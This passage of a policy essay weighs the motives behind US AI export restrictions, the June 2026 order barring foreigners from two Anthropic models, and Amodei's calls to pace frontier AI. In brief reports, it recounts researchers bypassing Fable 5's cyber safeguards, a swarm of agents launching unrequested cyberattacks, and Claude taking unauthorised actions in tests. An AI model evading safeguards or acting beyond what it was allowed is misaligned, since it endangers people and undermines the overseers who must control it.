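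Trump's officials dropped the rule, so the repeal is evidence about their motives rather than those of Biden's officials. They could have lifted Portugal's cap and kept the tight security requirements for the most dangerous model weights, but they stopped enforcing both. On the same day, they issued new guidance on smuggling, on training models with advanced chips, and on Chinese-made chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). So they were still worried about China getting American technology, but much less worried about powerful AI spreading to everyone else. That fits a dominance motive better than a safety motive, though an official who expected only America's adversaries to misuse AI might have done the same.

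Gupta and Reddie think the rule was easy to drop because it measured computing power instead of harm, so officials could remove a limit on chips without showing that an AI-assisted attack had become less likely. They also consider computing power a poor measure of danger, since Ukraine's army uses tiny models on computers about 14 times less powerful than an H200. If they are right, even officials who cared only about safety had grounds to replace the rule. But such officials would presumably have chosen a replacement aimed more directly at weapons, whereas the administration turned to selling American AI abroad.

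In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and software. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, had argued for this kind of policy. It said the government should make American AI the default in important foreign markets before China could take them, while enforcing strong security standards.

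Bermingham's *EU to curb AI chip flows to China as part of* reports that, a month after the order, the EU and the United States published details of a trade deal that included $40 billion of American AI chips. Washington, which in January had been limiting how many chips 17 EU members could buy, had by August obtained a promise that the EU would buy more. The deal also covered security standards to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", so some of the rule's safeguards returned as terms of the trade deal. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) criticises viewing allies as "export destinations" instead of partners with their own interests.

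Biden's and Trump's officials both wanted the world to run on American AI, but Biden's rationed chips while Trump's promoted them. As with the H20, a desire for dominance could explain either policy. Biden's officials were willing to annoy allies and cost American companies sales in order to slow the spread of the most powerful models. A government that cared only about market share would have been unlikely to do this. They may have feared what other countries would do with those models, or feared losing the lead, and the rule's security standards suggest that the first fear was real. But stopping a terrorist from stealing a model doesn't require keeping half of America's computing power at home, or capping chip sales to Portugal but not Ireland.

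## The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models

The diffusion rule put no new limits on using AI models over the internet, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing even the rule's controls on model weights. But in June 2026 the administration used export law to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two Anthropic models. The order lasted 18 days, which is long enough for engineers to fix a flaw but too short for the US-China rivalry to change much, so the episode is unusually close to a clean test of threat response.

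### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only a few trusted partners received it, for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

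Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Officials consulted the National Security Agency and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

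The two sides disagree about how much time Amodei had. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern behind the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

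On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but not Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

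### Why the order covered only foreigners

The order fits a safety purpose poorly, because an American criminal can misuse a hacking model as easily as a Canadian criminal can, but only the Canadian would have needed a licence. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans would have kept the best model on the market and everyone else would have lost it, which is what an official seeking dominance would want.

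The order's focus on foreigners does not reveal the motive behind it, because the Commerce Department was using export law, which covers only transfers abroad or to foreign persons. Officials would have had to write an order about foreigners whether they wanted the models off the market altogether or wanted to keep them for Americans. The legal tool is therefore a confounder, an outside factor that shapes the restriction whatever the motive. The same problem came up with the diffusion rule, which set no security standards for model weights stored in the United States.

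An observer can avoid the confounder by looking at what officials asked for before they turned to export law. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would have taken it away from Americans too. Officials and the source familiar with Anthropic agree on this, though they disagree about the deadline. A government that wanted an American monopoly on Fable 5 would have had no reason to make this request. The request is therefore better evidence of motive than the order's wording, and it suggests that the motive was safety.

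Export law also doesn't explain why the order covered all foreigners. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he cited a regulation about such users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries while the order applied to everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

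One practical argument for the wider scope is that a Russian agency could easily open an account through a company in Norway. But the wider scope also greatly hurt American interests, since the administration had made exports of American AI part of its plan for global dominance. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complaining that it was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". Officials who mainly wanted American companies to win foreign markets would have kept the order narrow or not issued it.

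### Doubts about the law

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order was based on the assumption that letting a foreigner use a model was a deemed export if the person was in the United States and an ordinary export if the person was abroad.

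That assumption is shaky because someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The order also broke with the Commerce Department's long-held view that remote access is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that the remote-access bill then before Congress would be unnecessary if the department could already regulate such access.

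The department's best argument would probably be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a copy, giving access is a little like handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this. It compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, but the rules explicitly exclude object code from deemed exports.

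Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had built on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June. It told a federal court in Washington that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

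The weak legal basis suggests that officials were improvising, though it isn't direct evidence of motive, since people stretch the law for good and bad reasons. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of models, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. A plan to reserve the best models for Americans would presumably have involved more preparation, while officials who had just heard something alarming might well have acted like this.

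### Whether other models were as dangerous

Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. It found that its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker might exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. All these models stayed on the market. If Anthropic is right, they were left unrestricted despite posing a similar risk, like the bait herring.

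Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, since it had filed for a stock market listing and was last valued at more than $900 billion. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter taking its side. The signers may have had interests of their own, since many defenders wanted the models back, but they also know how dangerous the flaws were.

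Officials didn't accept the comparison. In the calls on 12 June they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official might reasonably have feared that if researchers could partly bypass the safeguards in three days, somebody else would soon bypass them completely. Kimi K2.7 poses no such risk, because there is no stronger model behind its safeguards.

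Whether the treatment was unequal depends on the comparison. The bypass drew nothing worse from Fable 5 than anyone could get from other available models, so by that measure it was. But a better bypass might have produced something that no other model could. A cautious government can fairly consider that possibility, though it needs evidence that a small bypass makes a large one more likely. Anthropic replied that its testers had found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards.

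In the salmon dispute, a plausible comparison shifted the burden to Australia to explain the difference. Four members of Congress, two from each party, tried to put the same burden on the Commerce Department. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to one model, whether open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. In July, Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. A week later, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's claims.

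The government soon placed limits on OpenAI too. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. Anthropic's main competitor thus faced much the same restriction on its newest model as Anthropic did on Mythos 5. But OpenAI received its request before launch. Anthropic had already launched its model three days earlier when it received an order, backed by the threat of criminal penalties, and it had to take a product away from existing customers.

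### What it took to lift the order

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often, so some ordinary programming work went to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

When Lutnick withdrew the order, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen. In the restrictor's model, T fell, R stayed the same, and the restriction disappeared. A better classifier would not have given a government that cared only about dominance a reason to let China's neighbours, or China's front companies, use the model again. With Nvidia's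 H20 chip, by contrast, officials reopened sales even though its dangers had not changed.

However, Anthropic writes that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the new classifier can't have reduced the danger much. Officials may have overestimated the danger on 12 June and later realized it, in which case the order was still a response to danger as they saw it. Or they may have wanted something else from Anthropic and lifted the order when they got it.

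The government got a set of promises from Anthropic. Spencer Fane lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also said it would give officials early access to its most advanced models, share information about attempts to defeat its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. These promises are all relevant to safety, but they also give the government more say over what Anthropic releases, which some officials may want for its own sake. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

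Anthropic met the condition for lifting the order in 18 days, whereas China has no known way to end the chip controls. But the condition was very vague. Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people who described the talks in Fortune (2026). Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the order if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Because the exact commitments are secret, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping them, so a second order would be harder to interpret than the first.

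The price test also favours safety. The known terms include no share of revenue and no trade concession, although others may remain secret. The use of the lead offers less evidence. The order paused an American company's best models for Americans too, which a government obsessed with staying ahead would have disliked, but the pause lasted only 18 days.

### Retaliation as a third motive

So far the evidence favours safety over dominance. But the government had already been fighting Anthropic for months, and it may have had a third motive, which was to punish the company.

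The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its models without limits. On 27 February, a day after Amodei publicly refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

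In August a federal court in San Francisco ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court inferred the motive from what officials said, when they acted, and whether their conduct matched their stated reasons. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a danger on 3 March, and the next day its chief negotiator emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

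The court then asked whether the government *would* have taken the same steps without the wish to punish, and held that showing it *could* have was not enough. This test is useful for judging motives in other cases too, because a government can nearly always find an acceptable reason for a restriction, and having one is little evidence of why it acted.

An appeals court in Washington reached a different result in September on a separate designation made under another law. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two rulings conflict less on motive than they seem to, because an official can have adequate grounds for a decision and also hold a grudge. Neither ruling was about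 the June order, but the San Francisco court's three kinds of evidence can be applied to it.

The language about Anthropic was milder in June than in February, when the president called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". An unnamed official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, but that is at least a complaint about safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that month that the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and that the problem "should be easily resolved".

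The timing is also evidence against retaliation. The order came about a day after Amazon's warning reached the government, and 15 weeks after the break with the Pentagon. If officials had been waiting for a pretext, it came by chance from Amazon, one of Anthropic's own investors.

Officials' conduct is harder to read. Several agencies had been discussing or using an earlier version of Mythos since April, which suggests the government wasn't set on destroying the company. The June settlement apparently didn't require Anthropic to give in to the Pentagon either, since the company was still contesting the designation in September. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and that this fed suspicion. Bessent, who took part in the June calls, had publicly ended the Treasury's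 use of Anthropic's products in March. The talks also went more smoothly when Amodei kept out of them, and Lutnick addressed both of his later letters to another executive. Amodei's involvement shouldn't have mattered so much if the only problem had been a flaw in the software.

If retaliation is considered as a third possible motive, the order's quick withdrawal makes dominance unlikely but barely helps to distinguish safety from retaliation. Suppose an observer starts by thinking the three motives equally likely, and guesses that 60 percent of governments motivated by safety would lift such an order within three weeks of a fix, compared with 10 percent of those seeking dominance. The observer guesses 50 percent for governments that wanted to punish the company, since they might also relent once it had suffered and made promises. After the withdrawal, the probabilities become 50 percent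 for safety, 8 percent for dominance and 42 percent for retaliation.

To separate those two, an observer needs to know how the government treats a company it likes when that company's model raises the same worry. OpenAI, the nearest example, had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic falling out of favour, and the government still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic had no reason to do that, except perhaps to look even-handed. But a request is much less burdensome than an order.

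Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor. That seems right, but animosity was probably not the main factor. Fear of cyberattacks best explains why the government acted at all and why it stopped. Hostility may explain why Anthropic got so little time and benefit of the doubt, when a friendlier company with the same flaw might have received a week to fix it.

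### How allies read the order

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the order its staff needed an American licence to use the model. Allied governments and companies had no more warning than anyone else, and Axios reports that losing the models weakened their cyber defences.

The partial release on 26 June treated foreigners worse than Americans. Every organisation on the first list was American, so a bank in Ohio could use Mythos 5 to find holes in its systems while a bank in Frankfurt waited. Someone who wanted to prevent cyberattacks, whoever the victims were, would have wanted to protect both banks. Officials may have started with American organisations because they are easier to vet, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to add international partners. Officials were also worried that Mythos had already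 reached a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

European officials and other allies expressed frustration at their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that some Europeans had feared even before June that the United States would use access to AI as leverage. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) gives "Don't build your future on U.S. AI" as the likely lesson for foreign governments and companies.

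That lesson doesn't depend on the motive. A hospital in Lyon that loses its software overnight is harmed just as much if the US government meant well. Allies who believed that Washington had acted purely for safety would still have had good reason to look for a second supplier, especially since Lutnick had kept the right to bar foreigners again. Some of the alternatives are Chinese models, and the Commerce Department has no power to inspect their safeguards.

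## AI companies' calls for restrictions in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for restrictions on his own company, its American competitors and China. People are quicker to suspect the motives of a company that calls for restrictions than those of a government, because the company may profit directly when its competitors are restricted. But a company's motives are easier to test in one respect, because it can slow its own work without first passing a law.

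### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). On 12 September he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

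In the first of his three steps, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

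Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He didn't promise to train fewer or weaker models, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Puel calls the unilateral measures modest. Competitors could also match them easily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post the same day that his company "will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

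### A slowdown as long as the lead

The essay also asks for restrictions on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China would overtake them if they slowed by more. He therefore wanted to enlarge the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips and cracking down on distillation, which means copying a rival's model through its answers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

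This is the lead-as-safety argument, and Amodei explains how the extra time would be used, which its supporters often don't. He thinks another year or two spent on making models do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He says taking that extra time wasn't worthwhile in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them.

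But he fears more than accidents from a Chinese lead. He expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are preventing, and he also expects that if China avoids those risks, it will be able to "militarily dominate democracies". The first fear is about safety and the second is about who has power over whom, although a war would also kill people.

Amodei wanted chip controls long before he wanted a slowdown. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) and looked forward to "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". An Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 describes one possible future in which democracies defend their lead and another in which they squander it. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against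 distillation and faster adoption of American AI. According to The Decoder, the paper estimates that Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The paper argues that smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation nevertheless keep Chinese laboratories close to the frontier.

Anthropic already held its position on chips when its chief executive thought slowing down was impossible, so the need for time to slow down can't have been the original reason for it. He may have added that reason later. Fear of accidents also doesn't easily explain the call for faster adoption, though a government that uses AI widely might be better at defending itself.

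*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". So it doesn't offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown in China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in the Global Times, finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

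A person who cared only about safety might still refuse to trade the controls away, because chips are hard to take back and China could cheat on a promise to slow down. But others with the same fear of catastrophe rank the steps differently. Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasting, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would try to slow China down only if those talks failed. He thinks solving the problem will take many years, far more than any lead over China could provide. If he is right, widening the lead is at best a supplement to a deal, and a policy that makes the deal harder could lose more time than it gains.

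Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the lead became permanent, a danger that Amodei's argument leaves out. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That ratio makes a slowdown seem less dependent on new restrictions, although existing controls may be part of the reason it is so high.

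### The charge of self-interest

The former White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic since 2025 of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to serve its own interests. After the September essay, he wrote that people should "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to ask for nothing in return. He would rather let people sue over harmful products than have officials approve models in advance.

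Analysts in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, made the longest list of charges. The newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to go public, perhaps raising $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought that talk of a slowdown could make weak revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, argued in the newspaper's other article that a company whose product might decide the fate of nations looks like strategic infrastructure, which raises its valuation.

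The essay's timing is suspicious, but the danger had also just become more visible. METR had published an investigation of the OpenAI incident in late August, and Anthropic employees had spent the week before the essay warning that AI could cause human extinction. A chief executive acting out of either fear or greed would have wanted to publish the essay then, so its date doesn't help distinguish between the two motives.

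The spending on computing power is slightly better evidence. The Global Times lists a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale, another cloud company, and payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX and more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon. A company that expected to slow down a lot would have less use for this much computing power. But Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers and do safety research. Amodei had never proposed to stop training, and the contracts conflict much less with a call for pacing than they would with a call for a pause.

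Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that testing and audits would hurt small companies most. A simple calculation supports this. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a start-up with $200 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on them. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of the $65 billion in annual revenue that, according to Kahn (2026), it was on course for in August.

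However, Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, and anyone who trains a frontier model already has to spend enormous sums on chips, so an audit is unlikely to be what keeps a start-up out. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its main duties only on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Such rules mostly burden OpenAI, Google and the few other companies that can afford to comply.

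Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a subtler version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He says that Anthropic wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, so that only its competitors have to catch up. He is particularly critical of the outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government that can impose huge fines. Karpf argues that evaluators whom a company invites in will either end up working for it or be no match for its staff, and he compares them to the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

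Amodei partly answered this in the November sequel. He now wanted a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company and letting the government block the release of a dangerous model, and even its training or internal use. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a mostly critical commentary, quotes him as also wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposing letting companies escape lawsuits by showing that they had followed the rules.

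Those two positions are stronger evidence against regulatory capture than anything in the September essay. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. But Congress writes the law, and Anthropic could later accept worse terms and blame others for the compromise.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects three versions of the suspicion. The first is that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. The second is that they want to distract people from smaller harms such as plagiarism. The third, and most popular, is that they want rules that only a few big companies can meet. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

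His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for their work on deep learning, also took up activism. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

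This is a strong argument against the claim that companies invented the danger, but it does little to show why a particular company supports a particular rule. In Yandle's story, the Baptists were sincere and numerous, and the bootleggers profited anyway. The experts' fear of extinction also doesn't settle whether to restrict chip exports to China, since people who share that fear disagree about it.

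Alexander's second argument is about Amodei himself. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast interview, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race among developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

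The 2013 record nearly rules out that Amodei made up his concern to sell shares, because it predates the share sale by thirteen years. It is weaker evidence of how much weight he gives that concern now that he runs one of the most valuable companies in the world. A person can keep a belief for thirteen years while his interests slowly change which policies he thinks follow from it. The record bears slightly on whether his motives are mixed, because it shows that he wanted coordination among companies when he had no company of his own to protect.

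The third argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has some merit, because a company that tells everyone its product might kill them invites lawsuits, hostile laws and employees who quit in protest. Anthropic's warnings didn't win it gentle treatment in June, when the government gave it hours to withdraw its best model. But companies do try foolish plans, and the results don't make this one look foolish. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the November sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The extra shares that the banks then bought bring the total to about $93.5 billion, based on figures from Anthropic (2026). The warnings evidently didn't put investors off, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

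Alexander's arguments refute the theory that the safety concern is pure pretext, though Karpf doesn't hold that theory. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but complains that the concern "takes a back seat" to commerce, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Evidence that the concern is old, or that professors share it, can't refute that complaint.

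Karpf's own evidence isn't decisive either. Under Amodei's "race to the top" theory, a successful company with good safety practices pushes the rest of the industry to copy them. Success takes money, so someone who believed the theory would sell shares too. Amodei admits the theory's weak point, that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

### Why nobody can read the essay neutrally

Karpf writes that readers who believe Amodei is "the good AI guy" will see the essay as responsible leadership, while those who think he is a huckster will see it as more of the same.

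That is what Bayes' rule predicts when evidence is weak. An essay is easy to write, and Amodei would probably have written something like this one whether or not he was sincere. Suppose he was 1.2 times as likely to write it if he was sincere. A reader who began 80 percent sure of his sincerity should end up 83 percent sure, and one who began at 20 percent should end up at 23 percent. Each may feel that the essay has confirmed their view, because it fits what they expected.

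The solution is to look for evidence that is harder to fake. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) goes too far in claiming that moral concern and self-interest "cannot be" aligned. Sometimes they are, and then a company's conduct doesn't show which one motivated it. The useful cases are those in which a company harmed its own interests by acting on its stated beliefs.

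### The customers Anthropic turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese-owned business in Singapore lost access too. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been 4 percent of it.

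That is a substantial sum for a young company to turn down, and no law required it. A company that cared only about its next quarterly figures wouldn't have done it. But the ban doesn't show whether the motive was safety or dominance, because both aims can justify giving up money now. Anthropic's explanation included both. It said Chinese law can compel companies to share data and work with intelligence services, which is a safety reason if the models could help an army or a spy agency. It also said the customers could use distillation to build competing models. When Amodei defended his company against the Pentagon in February 2026, he listed the ban among the steps it had taken to protect America's lead in AI.

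The ban matches the danger only loosely. It cut off a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore but would not have cut off a European company that supplied the Chinese army. In the same week, Anthropic announced an investment round that included the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, which is also not a democracy. The cases differ because an investor doesn't necessarily get access to anything dangerous, but Anthropic was still stricter about its customers than about its investors. The ban may also have gained the company goodwill in Washington, although events in 2026 suggest it didn't gain much.

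### Whether Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic's earlier safety policy promised that if a model reached certain abilities, the company would stop training it unless it could be sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise any proposal that gets in its way, and this change fits that prediction.

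Anthropic did slow some work shortly before the essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training after Claude's unauthorised actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. But according to the Global Times, the Wall Street Journal observed in September that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work while urging others to do so.

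The larger steps came on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. More than 100 additional staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

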